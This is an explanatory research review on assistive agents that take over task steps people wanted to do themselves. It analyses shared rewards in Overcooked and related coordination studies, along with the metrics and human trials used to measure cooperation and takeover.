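# Assistive agents that take over tasks people wanted to do themselves

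## What does it mean for an assistant to take over someone's task?

An assistive agent is a computer program or robot that helps a person with a task by working on it alongside them. Code assistants, which suggest the next lines of a program while a programmer types, are a common example. Researchers also train agents to cook with a human partner in a video game, build houses with a player in Minecraft, or clear objects from a shared workspace. They mostly judge such agents by whether the pair finished, how quickly, and with how many points. An agent can do well on these measures and still take over the person's task, which means doing the part that the person wanted to do.

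In the cooking game Overcooked, for example, a player fills a pot with onions, waits for them to cook, then picks up a plate and walks towards the pot to serve the soup. The agent, which is nearer, fills its own plate with the soup first and delivers it. The team gets its points, and the player is left holding an empty plate.

### The game and its terms

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of Overcooked for research, and many later studies use it. Two cooks move around a small kitchen grid and try to serve as many soups as possible before time runs out. Dispensers supply unlimited onions and dishes. To make a soup, the cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, transfer the soup to a dish and carry it to the serving area. At each time step, a player can move in one of four directions,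 stand still, or "interact" with the square in front to pick something up, put it down or serve it, depending on what is there. Both players get 20 points for each soup served, whoever carried it, and the rules don't assign a job to either cook.

An episode is one complete run of a task, recorded step by step. In Carroll and colleagues' tests, an episode lasts 400 time steps. The 20 points for a soup are a shared reward, a single reward that the person and the agent both receive, whoever did the work. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, so five soups make a return of 100. Researchers who train agents often count later rewards for less by multiplying each reward by a growing power of a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. The return then becomes r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. With γ at 0.99, a soup that arrives a hundred steps from now counts for about 7 points instead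 of 20. Training adjusts the agent's behaviour to maximise the expected return.

Training takes millions of time steps, more than any group of volunteers could sit through, so researchers usually train or test an assistant with a human model, a program that imitates a person's actions. Carroll and colleagues made theirs by recording about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen and then fitting a neural network to predict which action a person would take in a given situation. The models were usable but crude. They sometimes got stuck, for example by walking into each other over and over, so the researchers added a rule that made a stuck model take a random action. Because a model of this kind copies what people did, it contains little information about what they would have liked to do but didn't.

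In Overcooked both players know from the start what earns points, but in many real tasks the assistant has to work out the person's goal. An assistance game models this as a two-player game in which the person and the assistant share a reward that only the person knows at the start. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to work from 2014 and 2016, which used the names "hidden-goal MDPs" and "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". In the paper's Minecraft version, the person can see a plan of the house to build, and the assistant has to infer the plan from the blocks the person places and breaks. For a programming task, the paper suggests, the hidden part could be a set of tests that the finished code should pass. In both examples the assistant has to infer what the finished work should be like, but neither example mentions which part of the work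 the person would like to do.

### Three conditions

An agent takes over part of a task when it does something that the person was able to do, wanted to do and had not handed over. The player with the empty plate meets all three conditions. The path to the pot was open and the plate was ready, the player was walking there to serve the soup, and the player had done nothing to hand the job to the agent.

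A person can be able to do a task without being the best one for it. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a kitchen in which the person has the shorter path to the onions and the agent has the shorter path to the serving area. A soup is ready, a second pot still needs an onion, and the person appears to be going for a plate. The team would earn the most points if the person turned round and fetched the onion while the agent served. An agent that assumes an optimal partner expects this and keeps moving towards its own dishes, so both go after the same soup. Carroll and colleagues rightly treat this as a failure to predict the person. But if the person wanted to serve and the agent gets there first, the team loses little, because the agent was the faster server, while the person loses the chance to do a step they wanted to do.

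A second example shows that ability should include what a person can do with some help. *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows an agent and a person on either side of an obstacle, with a coin to collect. Only the agent can move the obstacle. It can push the obstacle towards the person, pass through and take the coin itself, completing the task without the person. Or it can pull the obstacle out of the way and let the person take the coin. The person could not have reached the coin alone, so if ability meant unaided ability, the first outcome would not count as takeover. Nor could an agent ever count as taking over a task from the people who depend most on assistance.

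Some steps are impossible for a person whatever the agent does. In Forced Coordination, one of the five kitchens that Carroll and colleagues designed, one cook has the ingredients and the other has the pots and the serving area. An agent that serves every soup there is not taking over its partner's task, because the partner cannot get to the serving area.

A hand-over can be a request, a setting or a habit that both partners rely on. McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, let Overcooked players choose before a round whether to encourage the agent to deliver dishes or discourage it from doing so. A player who chooses "encourage" has largely handed over deliveries, while one who chooses "discourage" has clearly kept them. In code editors, accepting a suggestion is a weaker signal. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, describe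 a familiar pattern in which the programmer accepts a large block of code from the assistant, then spends time fixing the one part based on a wrong assumption. Accepting the block probably did not hand over every decision in it.

### What takeover is not

Much help consists of doing things that people could do themselves, and most of it is welcome. Programmers, for example, write a lot of boilerplate, which is routine code that hardly varies between programs. Ellis and colleagues train their assistant to complete predictable text like this and to stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. They argue that current training methods often push assistants to finish tasks on their own, when a good assistant should also leave important decisions to the person. A programmer who is glad to be rid of the boilerplate loses nothing when the assistant writes it, even though the programmer could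 have done so.

Clumsy help is a different problem from takeover. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from a version of Overcooked with two ingredients. The person dislikes onions and wants to cook tomato soup. The agent, whose training has settled on onion soup as the best recipe, doesn't adjust when the person chooses tomatoes, and the pair ends up with mixed soups that are worth nothing. The person's plan fails, as it does in the case of the empty plate. But in a takeover the step gets done, often well, whereas here nobody carries out the plan and the failure shows in the score.

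An agent can also do too little. In one kitchen, Carroll and colleagues found that an agent trained with a human model left most of the hard work to its partner. Other agents stood waiting for a soup from the top pot while the person was busy filling the bottom one. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, point out that people may make up for an idle partner, so the team's reward can still look good. They also note that in kitchens where one cook can do the whole job, a pair with an idle member can earn about as much as a pair that cooperates. The reward is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent does too much or too little. Fixing one problem can easily cause the other, because an agent that learns to keep out of the way may stop helping.

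### Why the wish is the difficult part

A good recording is often enough to settle two of the conditions. The positions of the players and the objects in their hands show what the person was able to do. Requests, settings and accepted suggestions show much of what the person handed over. It is harder to tell what the person wanted, because a recording of a game shows the players' movements but not the reasons for them.

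A player who walks towards the pot with a plate probably means to serve the soup, but may not want to. One player might enjoy serving and have been looking forward to it, while another is going only because nobody else seemed to be on the way and would rather keep filling pots with onions. If the agent takes the soup, it deprives the first player of something they wanted to do and relieves the second of a chore, yet the recordings of the two players can be identical at every time step. The same uncertainty applies to Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft assistant, which can work out the shape of a roof from the first few blocks and complete it while the person builds another part of the house. This is excellent assistance if the person finds roofs tedious, but it is takeover if they started the house because they wanted to build the roof.

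People also adapt to the agent, which makes a takeover harder to detect. Carroll and colleagues observed that players learned during an episode to anticipate an agent's habits and work around them. A player who has lost three soups to the agent may stop walking towards the fourth and fetch onions instead. An observer who started watching at that point would see the two dividing the work without competing for any soup, and would find nothing to object to.

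One response is to include the person's preferences about who does what in the model of the task. *Learning Human Contribution Preferences in Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks*, by Zhao, Simmons and Admoni, does this for a person and a robot who unload a dishwasher together. The person does not trust the robot with glasses and china, and would prefer to unload those and leave the cutlery to the robot. The reward is the sum of a term for finishing the task, a term for the robot's constraints, and a term for the actions the person would prefer to perform. Only the person knows the last term, so the robot has to infer it from what the person picks up. The preference here comes from distrust rather than enjoyment, but the reason does not affect whether the robot has taken something over.

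Unlike most models of shared tasks, the scheme explicitly represents what the person wants to do themselves. However, it provides limited evidence about real wishes. The simulations used a random number between 1 and 10 to represent how much the person wanted to handle each type of object, and the trial with people was a pilot with five participants. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that their formula covers only what people want to do themselves, not what they want the robot to do or leave alone.

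An experimenter can also tell participants what to want. In the robot assembly study *How to be Helpful?* (2017), the experimenter told participants to prefer that the robot not hold a part while they screwed it in place. The robot had no information about this instruction, and participants sent it an error signal whenever it held the part anyway. This design makes clear what participants are supposed to want and fairly tests whether a robot can adjust to a preference, but it cannot show what people want when nobody has told them.

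Most of the available studies measure something close to takeover rather than takeover itself. Biswas and colleagues count how often a player does something that an agent could build on, such as putting an onion on a counter within the agent's reach, and how often the agent fails to take it up. Frequent failures show that the agent is a poor partner, but not whether the player was offering the onion or just putting it down, or which of the remaining steps the player hoped to do. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) plants small faults in working solutions to 400 programming problems, so that the smallest repair for each is known, and measures how much more than that a model rewrites, which it calls over-editing. No programmer takes part in the test, so it doesn't show whether anyone would have minded the unnecessary changes.

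Questionnaires are slightly better evidence of a takeover, because they record the person's own view. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) reports a study in which 73 people played Overcooked with six kinds of agent and rated statements such as "The agent frequently got in my way." That statement doesn't distinguish obstruction from takeover, since someone who kept bumping into the agent in a narrow passage could agree with it as strongly as someone whose soup the agent had served.

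Gao and colleagues went further than most by asking 30 players of the team battle game *Honor of Kings* what they wanted to achieve in a match. A high personal score got more votes than winning, and gathering more resources was also among the top five goals. In one recorded match, an agent trained only to win competed with its human teammate for a monster that yields resources, and the teammate did not get them. In the same position, an agent whose training also included the players' goals left the monster to the person. This is about as close as these studies come to directly comparing a takeover with its absence. But the players voted on goals for a whole match, so the vote does not show whether this player wanted this monster.

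## Why does the team's score not show who did the work?

In a two-player game with a shared reward, the pair gets a single number at each time step. Let s stand for the state of the kitchen (where the cooks are, what they hold and what is in each pot), h for the person's action and a for the agent's. The reward at step t is R(sₜ, hₜ, aₜ), and the formula for the return is:

return = Σ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, hₜ, aₜ)

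The reward formula includes both the person's action and the agent's, so a designer could give extra points for soups that the person serves. The Overcooked reward gives 20 points for each soup served, no matter who serves it.

### Swapping the players

Suppose a soup is ready and both cooks stand next to the pot with a plate. If the soup arrives at step 50, the pair gets 20 points at that step, whether the person or the agent serves it. The return is the same provided the cooks are equally well placed in both cases for whatever comes next.

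The same reasoning applies to a whole episode. The two cooks have the same six actions and move at the same speed, so every episode has a swapped version in which each cook starts where the other started and makes the other's moves. The soups are delivered at the same steps and the return is identical, but a person who made every delivery in the original makes none in the swapped version.

The argument holds only if the reward depends solely on how the world changes and either player can make the change. Forced Coordination, a kitchen where one cook has the ingredients and the other has the pots, does not meet the second condition. Making six soups there requires passing at least 18 onions across the counter, so the score does reveal something about what each cook did. Cooperation is required in this kitchen because both players must act. Where one player could finish the task alone, cooperation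 is optional and the score reveals much less. In one kitchen where cooperation was optional, Biswas and colleagues found two pairs of agents that both earned 120 points, although one pair averaged about ten useful hand-offs and the other about two.

Researchers often add smaller rewards during training, but these do not help. Carroll and colleagues gave their agents bonuses for putting an onion in a pot, picking up a dish while a soup was cooking and lifting a soup out with a dish, and gradually reduced these bonuses to zero during training. Agents received each bonus for completing a step in the recipe, whether or not the person had wanted to do that step.

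### Six soups or seven

In episode A, the pair serves six soups and the person delivers all six. In episode B, which is the same length, the agent does nearly everything, and the pair serves seven soups, none of them delivered by the person. Without discounting, the return is 120 for A and 140 for B.

Now suppose the person likes serving and would give up v points of the team's score for each delivery they get to make. To them, episode A is then worth 120 + 6v and episode B is still worth 140. A is better if v is more than 3.33, a sixth of the 20 points the team earns for a soup. If the person had made one of the deliveries in B, they would make only five more in A than in B, and v would have to be more than 4.

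Someone who finds serving a chore has more reason to prefer B. If we subtract c points for the effort of each delivery the person makes, A is worth 120 − 6c, and B's lead grows from 20 to 20 + 6c.

| What a delivery means to the person | Episode A | Episode B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing either way | 120 | 140 |
| A pleasure worth 5 points | 150 | 140 |
| A chore costing 2 points | 108 | 140 |

The recorded return is 120 for A and 140 for B in all three rows. Collecting more episodes would make the average score more precise but would not give an estimate of v. To estimate v, a researcher would have to ask the players, or watch what they do when serving a soup themselves loses the team points.

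### Why speed favours the agent

A reward for speed is enough to produce the agent's behaviour in episode B, even if the agent has no tendency to push the person aside. Carroll and colleagues trained their agents with a discount factor of 0.99. Suppose a soup is ready, and the agent could deliver it in 4 steps while the person would need 10. The delivery is worth 20 × 0.99⁴, or 19.2 points, if the agent makes it, and 20 × 0.99¹⁰, or 18.1 points, if the person does. The difference is only 1.1 points, but nothing in the reward offsets it, so training favours the agent that takes the soup.

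A time limit has a similar effect even without discounting. Suppose the pair starts each soup only after serving the previous one, and a soup takes 63 steps when the person delivers it. In 400 steps they finish six. If the agent saves six steps on each delivery, a soup takes 57 steps and they finish seven, with one step to spare. This is the difference between episodes A and B.

The incentive disappears when the agent can earn more points by doing something else. Suppose that leaving the delivery to the person lets the agent fill a second pot and bring the next soup forward from step 40 to step 30. That soup would then be worth 14.8 points instead of 13.4. The gain of 1.4 is more than the 1.1 lost on the slower delivery, so the agent does better to let the person deliver the first soup. The incentive also disappears if the person is closer to the serving area, or if there is neither a discount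 nor a time limit.

In all these cases, the person gets to serve only while that helps the team's score. A pot filled with fewer than 20 steps left, for example, cannot finish cooking, so filling one is no longer useful and the agent is free to go for whatever soup is ready.

### Could the goal include who does what?

A defender of shared rewards can reply that the fault lies in the Overcooked reward, not the general approach. If people want to do certain steps themselves, an assistant that shares their reward should take that into account. Assistance games, in which the assistant has to infer the person's goal, allow for this. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines the reward as a function of the state, both players' actions and a hidden parameter θ that only the person observes. A designer can include the value v of a delivery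 in θ.

In the kitchen this would change the agent's behaviour. Waiting for the person is now worth (20 + v) × 0.99¹⁰, while the agent still gets 19.2 from serving the soup, so waiting is better if v is above about 1.24. The agent would not need an exact value for v. If it estimated that v was equally likely to be 0 or 5 and had no chance to learn more, it would use the average of 2.5 and wait. The person would also have a reason to make the wish clear, perhaps by setting off for the pot early, because both players gain when the agent understands it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe this incentive to teach as a key property of the framework.

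The reply is right about what the framework permits, but the goals researchers put into it mostly describe the finished product. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. The person goes first and can make two items. The robot can then make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The reward is θ times the number of paperclips plus (1 − θ) times the number of staples, whoever made them. θ lies between 0 and 1.

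A person who needs staples but enjoys making paperclips by hand might make two paperclips. If the robot starts with every value of θ equally likely and assumes that the person makes whatever scores best, it will infer that θ is above one half, settle on an average of 0.75 and make 90 more paperclips. The robot's reasoning is correct given its assumptions, but those assumptions don't allow for a person who likes making paperclips and needs staples.

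Later work uses much larger goal spaces of the same kind. In the Minecraft game of Laidlaw and colleagues, the hidden goal is a grid of blocks, and the reward measures only how much closer the building gets to it. For programming, they suggest tests as the hidden goal, and these would give the same result whoever wrote the code. An assistant in such a game starts with a probability for each possible goal and updates it as it watches the person. It gives no probability to a wish outside the list of goals, so if the person undoes its work because they wanted to do it themselves, the assistant can only treat this as a mistake or as evidence that the product should look different.

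Adding the wish to the list is easy in principle. Ten yes-or-no preferences about who does which step would multiply the number of goals by 1,024, a small increase for a game that already has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Modeling the human is probably harder. An assistant can learn what someone wants to do only if people with different wishes act differently and the human model used in training reproduces those differences. A model that only copies recorded games gives the assistant little evidence about those wishes, so its first guess about v might never improve.

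A few researchers have included the division of work in the goal, as Zhao and colleagues did in their dishwasher study. *Preference Learning on the Execution of Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks* observes that people differ in their abilities, experience and tastes, and so prefer different ways of dividing activities with a robot, and it offers two interactive methods for learning those preferences. Such work shows that the defender's proposal is feasible for small tasks, but it does not help an assistant trained on one of the usual goals, which score only the product.

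### How training settles on going it alone

An agent that learns from a shared reward has much the same problem as a researcher who reads only the score. Fulda and Ventura point out in *Predicting and Preventing Coordination Problems in Cooperative Q-learning Systems* that a simple learner receives a reward for what both players did but uses it to update only its estimate of its own action. If the agent stands still while its partner serves a soup for 20 points, it credits those points to standing still and starts to rate that action more highly.

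When Carroll and colleagues trained agents directly with competent human models, the agents in most kitchens never learned to play well and let the human model earn the reward alone. They avoided this by first training each agent with a copy of itself and then gradually replacing the copy with the human model. They did not need to do this in the Forced Coordination kitchen, where neither player earns anything unless both learn to play.

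An agent that learns only from its own actions can also undervalue good teamwork. Passing onions across a counter can be quicker than carrying them round it, but only if the other cook picks them up. Early in training, both cooks act mostly at random and most onions left on the counter stay there, so each cook learns to carry its own. Once both do, an onion left on the counter is even less likely to be picked up, and neither cook has much reason to try passing again.

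*Multicopy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2023) gives a simple set of payoffs with this effect. Two agents get 10 points each if both try a joint strategy, 5 if both play safe and 1 if only one tries. Suppose each agent has ten actions, nine of them safe, and picks at random. Trying the joint strategy then earns 1.9 points on average, and playing safe earns 4.6. Trying is the better choice only when the partner tries more than about 31 percent of the time, but a partner learning from the same experience will try less and less.

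This is the shadowed equilibrium problem. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing their own strategy alone. In *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat define an equilibrium as shadowed by another pair of strategies if a player who departs from the equilibrium alone can end up with less than the worst result of departing alone from the other pair. Their example is the climbing game, in which each player picks x, y or z and both receive the number in the table.

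| | Player 2: x | Player 2: y | Player 2: z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: x | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Player 1: y | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Player 1: z | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best payoff is 11, when both players pick x. But if player 2 picks at random, player 1 averages −6.33 with x, −5.67 with y and 1.67 with z, so both players move towards z. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Palmer, Savani and Tuyls, 2018) describes how player 1 then switches to y, which earns 6 against z, and player 2 does the same, raising the payoff to 7. They stop there because a player who tried x alone would lose 30 points for both.

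Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, found the same pattern in a game with movement. Two agents shared a small grid with two plants and a stag. Stepping on a plant earned an agent 1 point. Stepping on the stag earned both agents 5 points if they did it together and nothing otherwise. Agents that trained together in the ordinary way did not learn to hunt the stag together in any run. The reward was not fully shared, because only the agent that reached a plant got the point for it, but the agents failed for the same reason as in the kitchen, which is that an agent earns little by hunting until its partner also hunts.

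Biswas and colleagues use the shadowed equilibrium to explain why agents trained for Overcooked often ignore a partner who wants to cooperate. This is plausible, but a simpler explanation is that training doesn't favor cooperation when working alone and working together earn about the same, even if the agents explore cooperation thoroughly. When Biswas and colleagues added a reward for useful hand-offs, the hand-offs increased while the task score stayed about the same, which fits both explanations. Palmer and colleagues found that learners mostly reached the better joint strategies when they could watch each other make a decisive choice, and did worse when they chose out of sight. Overcooked players can always see each other, so shadowed equilibria may be less of a problem there than in the climbing game.

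Several methods can help learners find a shadowed equilibrium. An "optimistic" learner rates each action by the best result it has had from it and ignores worse results, treating them as the partner's mistakes. In the climbing game, player 1 would then rate x at 11, y at 7 and z at 5, and choose x. Matignon and colleagues report a proof that one method of this type finds the best joint strategy whenever the game involves no chance. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes a newer method that samples possible next states and learns from the most promising.

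These methods would help with an agent that ignores onions on the counter, but they would not help the player who wanted to serve, because they all search for the highest return. Even a learner that explored perfectly would choose episode B over episode A.

Lerer and Peysakhovich's remedy comes closer, because it uses recordings of the partners an agent will later meet. In a traffic game, some training runs settled on driving on the left and others on the right, and both worked equally well. Twenty recorded actions were enough to steer a new agent to the local custom. Recordings of people cooking could likewise teach an agent that whoever fetches the plate serves the soup, if the recorded players kept to that rule. This works most naturally when the possible customs score the same, as left and right do. If the person is slower at serving, the custom lowers the team's score, and the agent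 still earns more reward by breaking it.

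## What happens when people share a kitchen with a trained agent?

Recordings of real players take time to collect, so many researchers train their agents with varied simulated partners instead. Early versions of this method worked well as long as the partner wanted the highest score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* showed that these agents could do badly with a partner who wanted something else, and tried to fix this by giving the simulated partners preferences of their own. Biswas and colleagues later tested an agent of this kind and three others with people, and counted how often one player built on what the other had done.

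### The agent that spoiled the tomato soup

The usual training method has two stages. Researchers first train a pool of agents by self-play, in which an agent learns by playing with a copy of itself. They then train a final agent with partners from the pool, so that it has to adjust to different partners. In fictitious co-play (FCP), the pool also includes versions of each partner saved before it finished training, so the final agent also practices with weak players.

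The tomato case described earlier took place in a kitchen called Distant Tomato, where the cooks could make soup from three onions or three tomatoes. Each soup was worth 20 points. Tomato soup cooked in half the time, but the tomatoes were so far away that onion soup was the better choice. Every partner in the FCP pool learned to make onion soup, so the final agent never worked with a cook who fetched tomatoes during its training. When it later worked with one, it kept adding onions.

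With a scripted partner that only put tomatoes into pots, the FCP agent averaged 15.6 points a game, less than one soup is worth. Two other agents, whose training rewarded variety among their training partners, averaged 20.1 and 23.3. The extra variety hardly helped, because all the training partners were still trying to increase the same score.

The researchers' remedy, Hidden-Utility Self-Play or HSP, gives some of the simulated partners a hidden reward:

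hidden reward = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + …

Each φ records whether a certain event happened at that step, such as someone picking up an onion or putting a tomato in a pot. Each w is a weight the researchers drew at random from a short list. In Distant Tomato, picking up a tomato could be worth 0, 10 or 20 points to the partner, and putting an onion in a pot could be worth −10, 0 or 10. The partner learned to maximise its hidden reward while its teammate learned to maximise the ordinary score. The researchers trained 36 such partners, kept 18 that behaved very differently from one another, and added 18 ordinary ones. They then trained the final agent with this mixed pool.

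Paired with the tomato script, the HSP agent averaged 277.9 points, more than ten times as many as any other agent. The researchers had made sure that the script differed from every partner in the pool, so the agent had not already trained with it.

Sixty volunteers then took part, 12 for each of five kitchens. They first played freely with four agents and ranked them by helpfulness, then played 24 games aiming for the highest score. In the scored games in the Distant Tomato kitchen, the HSP agent correctly added a tomato to a partly filled pot of tomatoes 1.41 times on average, which the other agents never did. It put a wrong ingredient into such a pot 0.21 times on average, compared with 0.37 to 0.41 for the others.

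Players in this kitchen commonly described the HSP agent as the best partner, but it averaged 319 points with them across the two starting positions, while the other three agents averaged between 322 and 336. These differences are small, since scores typically varied by 60 to 80 points from game to game, but the scores alone give no reason to prefer HSP. The players' opinions may partly reflect the free play, when they could cook whatever they liked, whereas the scores come from games in which they had a reason to switch to onions.

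### Preferences that training still leaves out

HSP makes an agent better at working with someone who likes tomatoes, but the final agent learns to add tomatoes only because a mixed soup earns nothing. It still trains on the ordinary score, which does not include the partner's hidden reward, so it still has an incentive to take a soup that it can serve faster.

In every kitchen, the simulated partners' reward weight for delivering a soup was either −10 or 0, so a partner could dislike making deliveries or be indifferent to them, but none got a bonus for making one. An agent trained with these partners has therefore had some practice with partners who get a bonus for lifting a soup out of the pot, but none with partners who get one for carrying it to the serving area.

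Another kitchen, Many Orders, had three pots, and players reported that agents other than HSP ignored the middle one even when the player tried to use it. The HSP agent took 5.64 soups from that pot per game, compared with 2.03 or fewer for the other agents, and the team's score rose from about 320 to 383. Most players probably welcomed this, but the soup count would also have risen if the agent had been taking soups that players hoped to serve themselves.

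In earlier trials with people, the researchers had also seen a problem much closer to takeover. Players felt uncomfortable when the agent was much faster than they were and they could contribute little to the score. For the main study, the researchers slowed the agent to roughly human speed by making it wait seven steps before each of its own. This made the game better, but the published results are little evidence of how much an agent at full speed would leave for a person to do.

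### When one cook could do everything

Biswas and colleagues compared HSP and three other agents in Forced Coordination, where cooperation is required, and Counter Circuit, where it is optional. The distinction comes from planning research. In *A Formal Analysis of Required Cooperation in Multi-agent Planning*, Zhang and Kambhampati (2014) describe a problem by its starting state, its goal, and the actions each agent can take, then ask whether any one agent could reach the goal alone.

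Agents can need to cooperate because they have different abilities. For example, moving a parcel from one city to a town that is near another city but has no airport takes both a truck and a plane. Identical agents can also need each other. If two trucks are at a depot with two parcels, and each parcel has to go to the end of a different one-way road, either truck can deliver either parcel but can't come back for the other.

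Deciding whether a problem requires cooperation can take an impractical amount of computation, but in a small kitchen one can usually tell from the floor plan. Counter Circuit is a ring-shaped kitchen around a long central counter. Each cook can walk to the onions, the dishes, the pots and the serving area, so either could make every soup alone. Passing onions across the counter saves a long walk, but by definition cooperation is required only if no single agent could reach the goal, however slowly. Zhang and Kambhampati leave timing out of their analysis and note that adding it can only make required cooperation more common. With a tight deadline, for example, it might take two cooks to make a number of soups that one could eventually make alone.

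Counter Circuit is the more useful of the two kitchens for studying takeover because the agent there can do any step the person can.

### How an onion becomes a useful hand-off

To measure cooperation, Biswas and colleagues first convert the recording of a game into a list of true statements about the kitchen at each step, such as "this counter is empty" or "the soup in this pot is ready". They describe each action by the statements that must be true before a player can do it, the statements it makes true, and the statements it makes false. This way of describing actions comes from STRIPS, a planning system from 1971.

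When a person puts an onion on an empty counter, "onion on counter" becomes true and "counter empty" becomes false. Some steps later, the agent picks the onion up, which it can do only if "onion on counter" is true. The person's action has made the agent's action possible, and the two form an interdependence. In symbols, if the giver acts at step t and the receiver k steps later:

add(giver's action at t) ⊆ pre(receiver's action at t + k)

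Here "add" means the facts an action makes true, "pre" means the facts it requires, and ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right.

An interdependence is constructive, or a useful hand-off, if it meets two further conditions. First, the object must end up in the goal, so the onion must go into a soup that one of the cooks serves. Second, the giver must not get the object back later in the same state, and the receiver must not have held it in that state before. If the person hands the agent an onion, the hand-off is not constructive if the onion is still in an unfinished soup when time runs out, or if the agent puts it back on the counter for the person to collect. An onion that nobody collects is an unanswered attempt to cooperate.

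A player can hold only one object at a time, so someone carrying an onion who wants a plate has to put the onion down. If the agent then cooks the onion and the soup is served, the software counts a useful hand-off, even if the player was about to come back for the onion. A takeover could therefore raise the measure of cooperation.

Biswas and colleagues discuss a related problem in a search-and-rescue example. A nurse gives a medical kit to a colleague for a moment to free up space, takes it back and uses it to treat a patient. The basic rule would reject this useful exchange because the kit has returned to the person who gave it away. They solve this by labelling the kit "passed temporarily". A similar label could mark an onion that a player had only put down for a moment, but someone would first have to work out that the player intended this.

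### Partners that follow a script or imitate people

All four agents came from the two-stage training method and trained mainly to maximise the team's score. FCP and HSP are described above. Maximum Entropy Population-based training (MEP) rewards the partners in the pool for behaving differently from one another. COLE chooses its training partners based on which ones are hard to cooperate with.

In the first test, a scripted partner in Counter Circuit kept putting onions on the central counter for the agent to pick up, cook and serve as soup. Over 50 runs, COLE averaged 36 points and 0.60 useful hand-offs, when full cooperation would have produced 4.4. MEP averaged 43 points. Its average number of useful hand-offs is 0.83 in the paper's table but 1.83 in the text, both far below the 6.6 that full cooperation would have produced. COLE left 89 percent of the partner's attempts unanswered, and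 MEP left 76 percent.

HSP and FCP responded to none of the attempts and scored zero, so they weren't taking over the task, since an agent that takes over finishes it. The HSP result is surprising because in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, an HSP agent averaged about 148 points in the same kitchen with a script that put onions on the middle counter, and it passed onions with people more often than the other agents did. The two scripts differed, and the agents may have come from different training runs. Whatever the cause, we can't predict from one HSP agent how every agent trained by that method will behave.

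The test also gave the agent nearly all of the job. In a perfectly cooperative run, the scripted cook only fetches onions, while the agent fills the pots and serves every soup. A person in the cook's place who wanted to serve soup would not get to, even in a perfect run.

Biswas and colleagues next paired the agents with simulated humans. In Counter Circuit, the MEP agent and its partner earned 140 points with about one useful hand-off, while the COLE agent and its partner earned 100 with more than seven. This supports the idea that a pair can score higher while cooperating less, but simulated humans are a limited substitute for people. The HSP researchers compared people with models trained on their recordings, measuring each player's share of the deliveries and of the onions put into pots. The models covered only part of the range found among people, so the simulated partners may not include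 anyone who insists on making nearly every delivery.

### What happened with people

For the human test, Biswas and colleagues recruited 36 students from their university. Five took part in a pilot and 31 in the final study. Nearly two thirds of the 36 had not known the game. After a practice round, each participant played 16 rounds with the trained agents and answered six questions after each one.

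| Agent | Optional: points | Optional: useful hand-offs | Optional: attempts unanswered | Required: points | Required: useful hand-offs | Required: attempts unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.89 | 70% | 56.9 | 11.37 | 38% |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.92 | 82% | 44.1 | 8.69 | 40% |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.38 | 81% | 60.6 | 12.05 | 41% |
| FCP | 22.6 | 0.97 | 98% | 35.3 | 7.06 | 37% |

Points and useful hand-offs had a correlation of 0.81 in Forced Coordination, a kitchen where cooperation is required, and 0.19 in Counter Circuit, where it is optional. A correlation of 1 means the two rise together in a straight line, and 0 means there is no such relationship. Biswas and colleagues conclude that the score is a reasonable guide to cooperation in Forced Coordination but not in Counter Circuit.

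The high correlation is largely a consequence of the kitchen's layout. Every soup in Forced Coordination needs three onions and a dish from the other side of the counter, which takes four hand-offs. At 20 points a soup, COLE's average of 56.9 points is about 2.84 soups, which would need 11.4 hand-offs. The measured average is 11.37. The same calculation comes within 2 percent of the measured figure for each of the other agents, so in this kitchen the measure adds little information beyond the score.

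In Counter Circuit, COLE and its human partners made almost four soups a round, with only about one useful hand-off for every two soups, so most of the onions must have reached the pots without passing between players. The best team with the MEP agent made four soups with little more than one hand-off on average. These pairs scored points but mostly didn't use the counter to help each other.

### What counts as an attempt to cooperate?

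The share of unanswered attempts seems to be the most direct evidence that agents ignored people. In Counter Circuit, it ranged from 70 percent for COLE to 98 percent for FCP. But these figures may include onions that players put down only to free their hands.

In the other kitchen, Forced Coordination, the cooks can pass things to each other only by putting them on the counter, yet the agents left 37 to 41 percent of attempts unanswered. Some of these objects may have been surplus, or left over when time ran out, so some waste is normal even when both players have to cooperate. The higher figures in Counter Circuit suggest that the agents missed or ignored many offers, especially since they responded similarly to the scripted partner, whose offers were unmistakable. However, the figures do not mean that every unanswered attempt was a deliberate offer that the agent turned down.

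The participants' own answers were more favourable to the agents. In Counter Circuit, they rated their partner's responsiveness to their attempts to work together at an average of 3.33 out of 5, slightly but significantly above the neutral 3. They gave 3.31 to the statement that their partner had tried to work with them. They rated responsiveness higher in Forced Coordination.

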